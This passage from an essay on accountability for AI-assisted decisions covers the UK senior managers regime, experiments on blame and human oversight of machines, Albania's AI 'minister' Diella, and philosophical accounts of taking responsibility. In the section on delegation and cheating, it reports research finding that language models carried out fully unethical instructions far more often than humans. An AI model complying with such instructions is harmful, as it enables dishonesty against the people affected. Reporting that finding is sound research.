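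Her defence would be much stronger if the tool failed one customer in 10,000. A sensible pilot could easily miss a failure that rare, and there might be nobody to blame for the first few cases. The customers could still turn to the bank, because the FCA holds firms responsible for the outcomes their AI tools produce. There might therefore be a gap in blameworthiness but not in answerability or liability.

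The design is less convincing if regulators hardly ever use it. O'Connor calls the fine on Abarca a "relatively rare example" of enforcement against an individual under the regime, and it came almost five years after the migration. In the best-known earlier case, in 2018, the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for his own conduct in trying to identify a whistleblower, not for a failure to supervise.

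Managers may take the rules seriously even though punishment is rare, since the Treasury Committee apparently heard that worry about personal liability may be holding back AI in some areas. That worry can't be holding firms back very much, though, because a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England found that 86 per cent of them use AI, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*.

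The other common objection is that nobody knows what "reasonable steps" means for AI. In January lawyers were already asking the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings, as Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that the October guidance sheds little light on what the regulator expects. Lawyers who advise banks have an interest in finding rules unclear, but guidance without new requirements probably could not have settled what "reasonable steps" means.

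Doctors and drivers are also held to a vague standard of reasonable care, but courts have worked out what it means for them over a very large number of cases. Senior managers have few cases to learn from, and the TSB decision concerned a supplier's letter rather than a model's behaviour. The test is unclear partly because enforcement is rare, and regulators are probably slower to bring cases under an unclear test because they have to prove them.

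The government wants to halve the regime's burden on firms. In April 2026 it announced plans to take the detailed rules on Statements of Responsibilities out of legislation and let the regulators set their own. It would also let firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval. During the consultation, some respondents warned that having fewer senior roles could leave gaps in accountability or put too much on the people who remain. Several also said that the annual certificate firms give to staff below senior managers had become a formality. The changes need an act of Parliament, which the government has promised only when parliamentary time allows.

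## Experiments on who is blamed and whether overseers catch errors

Real cases can show that a signatory took the blame or that a reviewer missed an error, but not how often either happens, because the public mostly hears about cases that end in court. Experiments can help. Researchers can tell several groups the same story with one detail changed, such as whether the AI agreed with the doctor, and see whether the groups judge the doctor differently. They can also ask people to check a machine's answers and count the mistakes they miss.

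### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

The best-known experiments on blame concern cars and are now fairly old. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to read about a car with two drivers. One drove, and the other watched and could take over. Either could be a person or a machine. In one kind of story, both drivers made a mistake. The main driver kept going toward a pedestrian, the second driver failed to step in, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

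In the first study, with 786 participants, the human driver scored about 17 points higher than the machine. The machine was also blamed less when it had a human partner. Machines averaged 68 when they did both the driving and the watching, but a machine driving while a person watched scored 57 for exactly the same mistake. This is close to what Elish described, because the person's presence protected the technology.

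In other stories, the car was on a safe course until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether it was a person or a machine, so they were not lenient towards machines in general. News coverage of the Tempe crash can't explain the results of these first studies, because the researchers collected the data in 2017, before the crash.

However, the size of the effect varied a lot. The gap between the human and the machine was about 11 points out of 100 when the researchers presented the story as a newspaper article, but less than 3 when they repeated this with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The human was still judged more harshly in 33 of 40 demographic groups, so the direction of the effect is fairly well established. Awad and colleagues also argue that juries will be too lenient with car makers and that federal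 safety rules may be necessary. A 3-point gap is weak support for that, and the Florida jury in the Tesla case was not lenient with Tesla, although it assigned the driver the larger share of the fault.

In these stories the human always had a chance to prevent the death. A study from Delft University of Technology comes closer to testing for a moral crumple zone. According to IO+'s *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid*, people gave the driver most of the blame even when she could not reasonably have avoided the crash. If that holds up, many people do not apply the control condition when they read about an accident, or they assume anyone behind a steering wheel must have had some control.

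### When a radiologist overrules the AI

More recent experiments have asked members of the public to judge doctors, much as a jury would. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants, who read about two radiologists facing lawsuits. One had missed a bleed in the brain of a stroke patient, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers varied what participants learned about an AI that had examined the same images. The results for the bleed were as follows.

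| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Over 56 per cent |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50 per cent |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often it wrongly clears a scan | About 33 per cent |
| The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75 per cent |

In an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, participants judged a radiologist who made the same mistake in every version of the case. They judged her much more harshly if an AI had caught the mistake than if she had worked without one. They were more lenient when told the AI's error rate, which Bernstein thinks is because people otherwise tend to assume that AI gets everything right.

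It is reasonable to blame a doctor more for ignoring a correct warning, but she doesn't know at the time whether the warning is correct. If she overrules the AI and it was right, a jury will probably hear about it, whereas if it was wrong, the patient is fine and nobody sues. It is therefore safest for her to accept whatever the AI flags, even when she thinks it is mistaken. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, made this point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, adding that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests as a result.

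Petra Lind might feel the same pressure in her housing-benefit office. If she pays a flagged claim that turns out to be fraudulent, the flag will be in the file, but if she refuses an honest claimant because of a flag, she can point to the flag to support her decision.

The Penn State article mainly covers a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist saw no bleed. She looked at the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. According to a preprint of the study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75 per cent) thought she had failed in her duty when she looked once, compared with 74 of 140 (53 per cent) when she looked twice.

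It is encouraging that participants gave the doctor credit for forming a view before seeing the AI's answer, which is good practice. But the patient in the story suffered the same brain damage whether she read the scan once or twice. A hospital could adopt double reading because it looks good in court, without knowing whether it catches more bleeds. Double reading also takes longer. AJMC (2026) notes that the study can't predict what will happen in real cases, and that nobody knows whether reading twice would protect the doctor if the AI had also missed the bleed.

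### Do experts judge as the public does?

Ordinary people are the right participants for a study of American malpractice cases because they may serve on the juries that decide them. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) compared the two countries in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* by presenting the same case to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors.

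In the case, chemotherapy had harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her doctor had either followed the recommendation or rejected it. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, following it raised the doctor's ratings. Americans gave him an average of 5.45 if he followed the advice and 4.74 if he rejected it, and the German doctors gave him 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, following or rejecting it made no significant difference to his ratings in any group. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had found the same pattern among 2,000 Americans, so it seems to have lasted through several years of rapid change in AI.

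Participants clearly penalized doctors for overruling the AI in the radiology experiments, but only sometimes in the cancer experiment. This is probably because the radiology patient did have a bleed, so the AI was demonstrably right. The cancer patient was harmed whatever the AI had advised, so participants could not tell whether its advice was good. A doctor who overruled the AI by rejecting the standard dose was also departing from ordinary practice, and would have looked eccentric even without the AI.

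The differences were also modest. Even the lowest average ratings were above the middle of the scale, which suggests that participants, on the whole, leaned towards thinking the doctor reasonable. The German doctors generally gave higher ratings than the public but agreed with them about which decision was worst. This is some evidence that findings from laypeople carry over to professionals. However, the doctors all came from four university hospitals and judged a colleague in their own field, so their ratings may not help much in predicting how an appeals tribunal would judge a benefits official.

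### How responsible people feel behind a machine

The participants in these studies judged somebody else, but *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) asked people to judge themselves. In the experiment, 274 online participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. On each flight, something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and an alarm handed control to the participant, who had seven seconds to choose one of six actions on the screen or reject them all. For some participants, an AI had greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving only four, two or one. The last flight ended in a crash whatever the participant chose, and afterwards everyone rated how responsible they were for it.

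People who had only one available action felt much less responsible than the others. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had been less able to foresee it. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Lind's screen, which shows a single recommendation with buttons to approve or reject it, is most like the version with one action.

The participants who felt less responsible didn't hold the drone's developer more responsible to make up for it. (The paper is inconsistent about whether they held the system itself more responsible.) This looks like a small responsibility gap in the participants' own minds. It doesn't establish that they were less responsible, since people can be wrong about their own responsibility. Faas and colleagues worry that designers could add a useless second option to make it look as though the overseer has a choice. Since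 two options were enough to restore people's sense of responsibility, an employer could do this quite easily.

Experiments on cheating also suggest that people behave differently when they act through a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people tasks they could profit from cheating on and let them instruct a machine to do the work. People asked for more cheating when they could give the machine a general goal or examples to learn from than when they had to say exactly what it should do. This was true whether they had chosen to use the machine or been required to.

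A likely reason is that a goal like "earn as much as possible" lets people profit from the cheating without asking for it, and perhaps without admitting to themselves that they are doing so. A head of department who tells an AI agent to "maximise recoveries" from benefit claimants could do the same, and could later say truthfully that she never told it to demand money from anyone who owed nothing.

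Köbis and colleagues also compared large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with human assistants. People did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Employees objected to both Robodebt and Horizon, though their bosses ignored them. A department that replaces such employees with software may lose their objections too.

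These results could be consistent with the ones about drivers and radiologists, where blame shifts to the human, because the experiments measured different things. The cheating experiments measured what people asked for and the drone experiment measured how people saw their own role, while the driver and radiologist experiments measured the opinions of bystanders. Lind might approve refusals all year feeling that the system was making the decisions, and then discover that everyone else thought she was.

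### How well people check a machine's answers

Blaming an overseer for a missed error is fairer if people in her position usually catch such errors. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards for human oversight. The first is that the overseer takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The second is that she detects and corrects individual errors. The third is that she and the machine do better together than either would alone, which researchers call synergy.

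Most of the measurements concern synergy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, an AI alone and people working with the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, as a signatory does. To compare experiments that measured different things, the paper expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results are spread. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

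People working with an AI did much better than people working alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, would have done alone, by 0.23. Adding the AI improved people's results by 0.46 when they were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person worsened the AI's results by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time, and people working alone were right 55 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing. People who saw the AI's answers were right 69 per cent of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. When the same researchers used photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI were right 90 per cent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people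 who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

In a thousand hotel reviews, the AI gets 270 wrong. With a person making the final decision, 310 are wrong. If people corrected 90 of the AI's mistakes, they must also have turned 130 of its correct answers into wrong ones. Someone could conclude from the 90 corrections that oversight works, or from the higher total that it does harm.

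Overseers reduce the number of errors only if they correct more wrong answers than they introduce, and this gets harder as the machine improves. If one in fifty of the refusals on Lind's screen is wrong, there are 49 correct refusals for every wrong one. Even if she catches half of the wrong ones, she must overturn fewer than about 1 in 100 of the correct ones to reduce the total number of errors.

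But some errors in a benefits office are worse than others. Wrongly paying a claimant may cost the agency a few hundred pounds, while a claimant who is wrongly refused may lose his home. Lind could therefore lower the office's accuracy and still do more good than harm. The averages in these experiments don't reflect this, or show whether people are better at catching rare, disastrous mistakes than ordinary ones.

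The experiments provide evidence that people accept a machine's wrong answers because of automation bias and reject its right ones because they distrust machines. The hotel-review participants rejected too many of the AI's right answers to benefit from it fully, but they may also have accepted some of its wrong ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's explanation or confidence level made no significant difference. Neither did the type of participant, though the experiments included doctors, students and online workers. Results varied so much between experiments that expertise may still help in particular jobs, as it did for the people who were good at identifying birds.

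These experiments tested machines from 2023 or earlier. AI has since become much more capable, so it presumably outperforms the person checking it more often. But in a 2026 review of the field, Gaube and colleagues still conclude that overseers can miss wrong outputs and introduce errors and biases of their own.

The drone experiment supports the same conclusion. In the first nine flights, the AI never greyed out the correct action. Participants left with only that action made better decisions than everyone else. Those with two options did no better than those with six, even though the AI had removed four wrong actions. So accuracy improved only when people had no meaningful choice left, which was also when they stopped feeling responsible.

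The AI was perfect on those nine flights because the researchers made it so, so the results don't show that people should always obey it. On the tenth flight, every option led to a crash, and participants mostly accepted the AI's choice. In the group that saw a single action, people rejected the AI's choice only 22 times over all ten flights, so at most about a third of them can have rejected the last one. That is a disappointing result for a safeguard, though not a clean test of automation bias, since rejecting the action would not have saved the drone and some participants may have realised this.

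### Laws that rely on human checks

Many laws depend on people catching AI systems' errors. In a 2022 review, Ben Green doubts that they can do this well and argues that requiring human oversight gives agencies and their suppliers a way to avoid accountability. An agency can buy a questionable system, have an official sign off on its output, and tell critics that a human makes the final decision.

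Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to show that an algorithm was appropriate for the task and give evidence that its proposed human checks would work. The public would then have a chance to review the case. Under the law on automated decisions, by contrast, the question of whether a reviewer's involvement was meaningful usually comes up only after somebody complains.

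Green's review is older than today's language models and relies on experiments that often used laypeople. Well-trained officials with enough time may do better. If so, an agency should have little trouble demonstrating it, and Green's rule would let the system go ahead.

### From fictional cases to real officials

Experiments with fictional cases, which psychologists call vignettes, differ greatly from trials. A participant reads a page and answers a few questions, while a juror hears witnesses and lawyers for days or weeks and then has to agree on a verdict with eleven others. Awad and colleagues accept that real news stories contain upsetting details and that commentators and community leaders influence people. But they point out that the research finding large differences between imagined and real cases is mostly about what people say they would do themselves. Opinions about strangers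 may be more reliable.

The stories are also all about disasters. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a 2026 study of a fictional legal decision, lists this as a limitation. It also notes that its three versions of the case differed in several ways at once, so it could not show whether people's judgements depended on what the AI did, how much authority the human had or how easily the human could intervene. Lind's situation differs from a doctor's in all three respects.

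People who spend half an hour watching a simulated drone are also not much like officials. Lind has training and years of experience. But she also has a queue of several hundred claims, a manager who counts them and a system that was right the last forty times, and these conditions are unlikely to make her more alert.

With those reservations, the two kinds of experiment support part of the claim that overseers take the blame for errors they seldom catch. Onlookers do tend to blame the person working with the machine, at least in some settings, and are harshest on a person who overruled it and was wrong. The experiments don't establish that overseers seldom catch errors, because the pooled results measure overall accuracy, and overseers may catch a fair number of errors while creating others. They do show that when the machine is more accurate than the person, giving the person the final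 decision usually doesn't improve on the machine's results and may make them worse.

These effects also reinforce each other. If onlookers punish people for overruling a machine that was right, officials have a reason to overrule it less often, including when it is wrong. They will then catch fewer errors and be held responsible for some of those they sign off on.

Jurors in the radiology experiment were more lenient when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. In Lind's case, it would be at least as useful to know how often her colleagues, with the same screen and the same three minutes, miss a refusal like the one she signed. Her agency could find out by putting refusals it knows are wrong into its officials' queues and counting how many they stop. If nearly everyone misses them, it is hard to see how Lind was careless, and the director should have known that the check was not working.

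## Albania's AI minister and the prime minister who answers for it

The people in those experiments had no say in how the machine worked. Albania has tried nearly the opposite. In September 2025 its president made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for Diella, an AI system that Rama had introduced as a member of his new government. Rama can presumably change Diella or switch it off, but he is far removed from the individual decisions it might affect.

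### From chatbot to minister

Diella, whose name means "sun", began as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for public services. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* (2025), it was created in cooperation with Microsoft and first appeared in January 2025 to help people navigate the site and get official documents. A profile from the government's website, reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, lists 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 documents bearing Diella's digital seal. A seal of this kind normally shows that a document is genuine, so applying one is more like stamping a certificate than making a decision.

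On 11 September 2025 Rama told an assembly of his Socialist Party that Diella would be the minister for public procurement. Diella would assess every bid for a public contract independently and objectively, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). The German broadcaster DW quotes Rama's promise that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Procurement is one of the most corruption-prone parts of the Albanian state, and Rama argued that bribery and nepotism would decline if officials had less discretion, as Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) recounts.

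### "Creation and functioning"

President Bajram Begaj then signed two decrees. Decree 331, of 12 September, appointed Rama prime minister. Its second article also gave him "responsibility for the creation and functioning of the Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence 'Diella,'" as translated in Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). Decree 333, of 15 September, appointed the cabinet and gave Rama the same responsibility.

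Neither decree appointed Diella to a post, and Diella was not among the cabinet's 16 members. According to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025), Begaj stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post when journalists asked whether the arrangement violated the constitution. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concluded two weeks after the announcement that the system was "not really part of the government". The government's own profile nevertheless calls Diella the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, and Rama answers for the system.

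Being responsible for something can also mean being in charge of it. CP24 reports that analysts read the clause as giving Rama authority over Diella, and the opposition objected to it partly for that reason. NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025) reports that the Democratic Party saw the arrangement as part of a tendency by the ruling majority to concentrate power.

### What Diella has decided

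There is little sign that Diella decides tenders. The government's profile describes Diella's mission as making public services easier to use, digitising state documents and processes, and bringing AI into the country's most important sectors, but does not mention tenders. In November 2026 the Constitutional Court described the platform as an instrument for processing procurement data faster and more efficiently to prevent unlawful acts (judgment summarised in Radio Nacional, 2026). By that description, Diella would help the officials who award contracts rather than replace them.

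The Court also said that software cannot take over a public power. If so, whoever had the legal power to award a contract before Diella still has it, normally the public body doing the buying, and an official there must still sign.

Even if Diella did score the bids, it could remove only some of the opportunities for corruption. Officials would still decide what to buy and write the requirements. If one of them wrote a specification that only his cousin's company could meet, that company would win even if the scoring was fair. People also have to build and maintain the software. Tirana Times wrote in February 2026 that Albania had seen a wave of corruption investigations, particularly into procurement and large infrastructure projects, and that institutions involved in digitalisation had themselves been linked to controversy.

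One dispute concerns the government's use of the actor Anila Bisha's face and voice for Diella. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) describes Bisha watching the live presentation at home with her family on 11 September. She says her contract allowed the state to use her image for the e-Albania assistant and that nobody asked her about a minister. In February 2026 she asked the Administrative Court in Tirana to suspend Diella until it had ruled on her case. She couldn't sue Diella, so she sued the Council of Ministers, the National Agency for Information Society, a state-owned company called Apel, and Rama himself. The government's media agency called the lawsuit meaningless but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court.

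Holding Rama responsible makes sense in a case like this. Bisha is complaining about the choice to turn an assistant into a minister. Rama announced that choice himself, and he could have had somebody read her contract first. A complaint about a particular tender would be much harder for him to answer.

### Why the Constitutional Court rejected the petition

Thirty-nine Democratic Party MPs asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the two clauses about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure, which only parliament can do, and had given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law. They also argued that the clauses broke the constitutional rules for appointing ministers. The Court considered the case on 26 May 2026 and rejected it by a majority on 8 October. It published its reasons on 9 November.

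The judges considered three of the kinds of case that the constitution allows the Court to hear. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) prints the statement they issued in October.

The Court can strike down general rules made by central or local authorities if they conflict with the constitution. The judges held that the clauses were not general rules, because they applied to one person, the newly appointed prime minister, and did not create any power or structure by themselves.

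The Court can settle conflicts between branches of government, but the judges held that these MPs could not bring such a case because they had not identified any power of their own that the president had interfered with.

The Court can check whether a person may hold a constitutional office, but the judges found that Diella is not a person, whatever words the decrees used. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), a news report that quotes the judgment at length, reports that they considered Diella an AI program that has no rights of its own and cannot act independently, so the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. They also found that it is not a ministry, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own.

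The decrees therefore remain in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) notes, but the Court did not rule that they were constitutional. The Bosnian outlet ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* made this point on the day of the ruling, and the full judgment confirmed that the Court had declined to examine the merits.

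Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026), they thought a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They said that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the law on how the government is organised and was not only a matter of politics or image.

The majority and the dissenters agreed that a machine cannot be a minister. The majority concluded that there was no minister to review, and the dissenters that the clauses were unlawful. The majority's view usefully strips the title of any legal effect, but it lets a government avoid the constitutional rules on ministers by giving the title to something that could never hold the office.

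### Which parts of the ruling are binding

Lawyers distinguish a court's holding, which is what it had to decide to reach its result, from its other comments. This distinction matters most in common-law countries, and Albanian lawyers may draw it less sharply. Here, the Court held that it could not review the petition on any of the three grounds. Its finding that Diella is a platform without legal personality is also part of the holding, because the judges relied on it to dismiss the question of eligibility.

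In comments separate from the ruling, the judges wrote that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. They said responsibility for anything done through AI always stays with the body or official to whom the law gives the power, and that technology is no excuse for avoiding it. They also wrote that public bodies need a clear legal basis for using AI, especially where its results could affect people's rights. The other safeguards they called for were human oversight, protection against cyberattacks and biased results, and a way to suspend a system if its data may have been manipulated.

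The Court would have rejected the petition even without its point about public powers. But the judges included that point in their short October statement and derived it from the rule of law, so they plainly meant officials to take notice. An Albanian court deciding who was liable for a faulty tender would probably start with that point.

One judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had said too much. He thought the result needed only the finding that the clauses concerned one person and were not general rules. He objected to the majority's discussion of eligibility and disputes over powers because the MPs had not asked for either. He argued that judges may choose which law applies to a request but may not change the request. He worried that if someone later brought a proper case on whether an AI system can be a minister, the Court might treat the question as settled under *res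 judicata*, the principle that a court will not reopen a matter it has already decided.

His objection is a little too strong, since the MPs did complain that the clauses broke the rules for appointing ministers. But accepting it would make the holding much shorter, and even the description of Diella as a platform without legal personality would be only comment.

### Who would answer for a bad tender

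Suppose a town wants a new roof for its school and uses Diella to rank the bids. Diella misreads the cheapest roofer's insurance certificate and ranks that bid last. An official accepts the ranking and signs a contract with another roofer.

If later courts follow the Constitutional Court's comments, the town can't blame the software. The roofer will know to challenge the town, which may have to pay him even if its official wasn't careless. That would close the liability gap, which is worthwhile because public bodies could otherwise blame their software.

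It doesn't tell the roofer why he lost, though, and the official may not know either. Rama's promise also leaves open whether she can overrule the ranking. If she can, some of the discretion that Diella was supposed to remove comes back, along with the opportunity for a bribe. If she can't, she could easily end up in a moral crumple zone. The least bad solution is probably to let her overrule Diella but make her publish her reasons, so that a corrupt choice at least leaves a public record.

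Rama is even further removed. He answers for the "creation and functioning" of the system, so his position is roughly that of the director of Petra Lind's agency. The decrees don't ensure that he would know about the school roof, and they don't specify his duties, whereas Carlos Abarca had a written Statement of Responsibilities at TSB. The judges held that the clause about Diella isn't by itself a sufficient legal basis for new obligations.

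One way to understand Rama's role is as ordinary political responsibility. Like any prime minister, he would have to answer for his government's software even if no decree mentioned it, but the clause at least makes this explicit. MPs know whom to question, and he has the power to fix the system and depends on voters for his job. This makes him a much better person to hold responsible than a low-level administrator.

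The other is that Rama is responsible for the machine in name only. The inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits could question officials who knew what had happened. If Diella ranked the bids and officials merely signed, Rama would have no such official to ask. He could also truthfully say that the law made the town responsible for the contract, so the Court's comments, meant to stop officials from blaming the machine, might help a prime minister blame an official.

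The way Prime Minister Edi Rama talks about Diella doesn't inspire much confidence. At a conference in Berlin in October 2025 he said, half jokingly, "She is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father." A company bidding against one of the government's friends would not want the system scoring its bid to be loyal to the prime minister.

For now the first reading fits the facts better, because Rama seems to be answering for an IT project with an unusual title. The second would become more convincing if Diella started to rank bids and the government kept no record of how Diella scored each one and why. With such a record, Rama would still know nothing about the school roof when the contract was signed, but he could find out when somebody asked him.

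## Whether agreeing to answer for a machine makes a person responsible

Edi Rama accepted the post of prime minister under a decree that made him responsible for Diella. Carlos Abarca accepted a written list of duties at TSB and later signed a statement vouching for his supplier. Agreeing to answer for a machine may give a person no more control over it, so it isn't obvious what the agreement changes, or whether it removes their grounds for complaint if the machine fails.

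### A blank cheque for a robot's crimes

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that it would be unfair to pick out a commander after a massacre and punish her for what an autonomous weapon did. But they think he overlooked that she could agree beforehand to be punished.

Under a proposal called "blank check" responsibility, a president or general would accept blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons did in a war, even if nothing except the agreement connected her to a particular killing. The army would make this a condition of the post, and she would get the prestige of high office in return. If a robot behaved well, she would get the praise too. If it committed a crime, she might lose her rank, pay a fine or go to prison.

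Champagne and Tonkens admit that this works like scapegoating, because the link between the person and the crime exists only because people have agreed to it. They think informed and unforced consent makes it fair, since the commander vouches for the robots herself, while a scapegoat is chosen by others. Anyone who forces her to sign should answer for the robots instead.

The proposal has practical appeal because a commander who might go to prison for a robot's actions would probably test it thoroughly or refuse to use it. Champagne and Tonkens, who don't endorse such weapons, suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign. If none would, that would be a good reason not to build the robots.

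They compare the commander to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' conduct as part of the job. But a captain also has to train and supervise her officers, and people who blame her usually suspect that she did this badly. Under modern law on war crimes, a commander's liability similarly depends on whether she knew, or should have known, what her troops were doing and failed to stop them. These examples support holding commanders to a high standard of supervision, but they don't show that a commander who meets the standard can still deserve blame.

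### Why consent can't create fault

Maximilian Kiener, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that the agreement makes no difference to blame. If the commander tested the weapon properly, had good reason to use it and could not have foreseen the massacre, she was not at fault. Blaming someone means holding that they were at fault, so it would be a mistake to blame her, whatever she had signed. If she skipped the tests, she is to blame for that, and would be even if she had signed nothing. Kiener compares her to someone who declares that he deserves to be hated, since his declaration doesn't make it right to hate him.

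Some philosophers think blame is a judgement about a person's conduct, others a kind of anger, and others a change in how people relate to someone who has damaged a relationship. Kiener argues that on all of these views, blame requires fault.

Suppose Petra Lind's contract says she accepts the blame for every wrongful refusal of housing benefit. A claimant who lost his flat may be furious with her at first. But when he learns that her login gave her no access to his letter, the contract gives him no reason to stay angry with her, and it might well make him angrier with its author.

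Champagne and Tonkens could reply that the criminal law sometimes punishes people who are not at fault. Kiener answers that it mostly does so for minor regulatory offences that carry little stigma, and that the burden normally falls on whoever profits from a dangerous activity. A war crime carries a terrible stigma, and a general is not the main beneficiary of the robots.

Her consent might make up for this if it gave her some control over what she was liable for. But she consents once, when she takes the post, before she can know what the weapons will do. Letting her decide case by case would give her more control, but she could then decline the worst cases, and nobody would be liable for them.

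### Promising an explanation

Kiener thinks people can still make themselves *answerable* for what a machine does, simply by saying that they take responsibility for it. He compares this to making a promise. If Lind promises to help a friend move house, the friend gains a right to her help and can release her from the promise. Similarly, someone who takes responsibility for a machine's harm gives the victim a right to an explanation, and perhaps to an apology and an effort to prevent a repeat. The victim can insist on these or waive them. Kiener thinks this matters because it treats the harm as something between people and not just as a misfortune or an insurance claim.

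Unlike Champagne and Tonkens, he thinks people can take responsibility after the harm as well as before it, but only if they had some part in developing or using the system. If a stranger tried to take responsibility for the lost flat, the claimant might feel insulted or suspect that the stranger was protecting someone.

Kiener concedes that people may not take responsibility if doing so is voluntary. An employer could make taking responsibility a condition of certain jobs, which he considers acceptable because explaining oneself is a much lighter burden than being punished.

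The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for things that reflect their own judgement. On his view, a commander whose judgement was faultless has nothing to answer for. Kiener replies that her earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough to make her answerable. Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, adopt this reply in their account of AI agents. In a book, Kiener (2025) defends this idea, which he calls *strict moral answerability*.

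The reply is fairly convincing, but it makes the signature less important. The director of Lind's agency had a chance to take precautions whether or not she signed anything, so she owes the claimant an explanation. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that the trouble with AI is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. If he is right, a signature mainly settles which of several answerable people has to reply first. That still helps a claimant, who might otherwise spend months being passed between the agency and its supplier.

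A promise to explain is also worth little if the person can't find out what happened. Lind could agree to explain every refusal and then discover that the supplier won't show her its records. She would owe the claimant an explanation she couldn't give. The agency should get access to the records before asking for her promise.

### The father and the delivery company

People also take responsibility for things unrelated to machines. Boll (2024), in *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility*, lists accidents, historical injustices and other people's actions among the cases philosophers have discussed. Nobody can take responsibility for the movements of the planets, but David Enoch argues in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* that a person can become responsible by an act of will for what lies at the edge of her agency, such as what her child or her country does,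 and that she sometimes has a duty to do so.

Goetze (2021), in *Moral Entanglement*, gives the example of Alex, whose teenage daughter commits an armed robbery and injures several people. Alex didn't raise her badly or push her into crime, but he apologises to the victims and offers to help with their medical and repair bills. If he had only pointed out, correctly, that he hadn't robbed anyone, most people would have thought less of him.

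On Enoch's account, Alex is not responsible until he takes responsibility, but he has a duty to take it. Goetze thinks this adds an unnecessary step, because Alex already has a duty to apologise as her father. If Alex did nothing, people would criticise him for not apologising, and it would be odd to criticise him for not taking on a duty to apologise.

Goetze calls this kind of connection *moral entanglement* and says it comes in degrees. If Alex had told his daughter to commit the robbery, he would share the blame for it. A citizen who takes no interest in politics has a weaker connection to her government's unjust war, so she might have a duty to do something about it only if she accepts one. An emigrant with few remaining ties to the country might owe nothing. Goetze later applied the idea to autonomous systems in *Mind the Gap* (2022).

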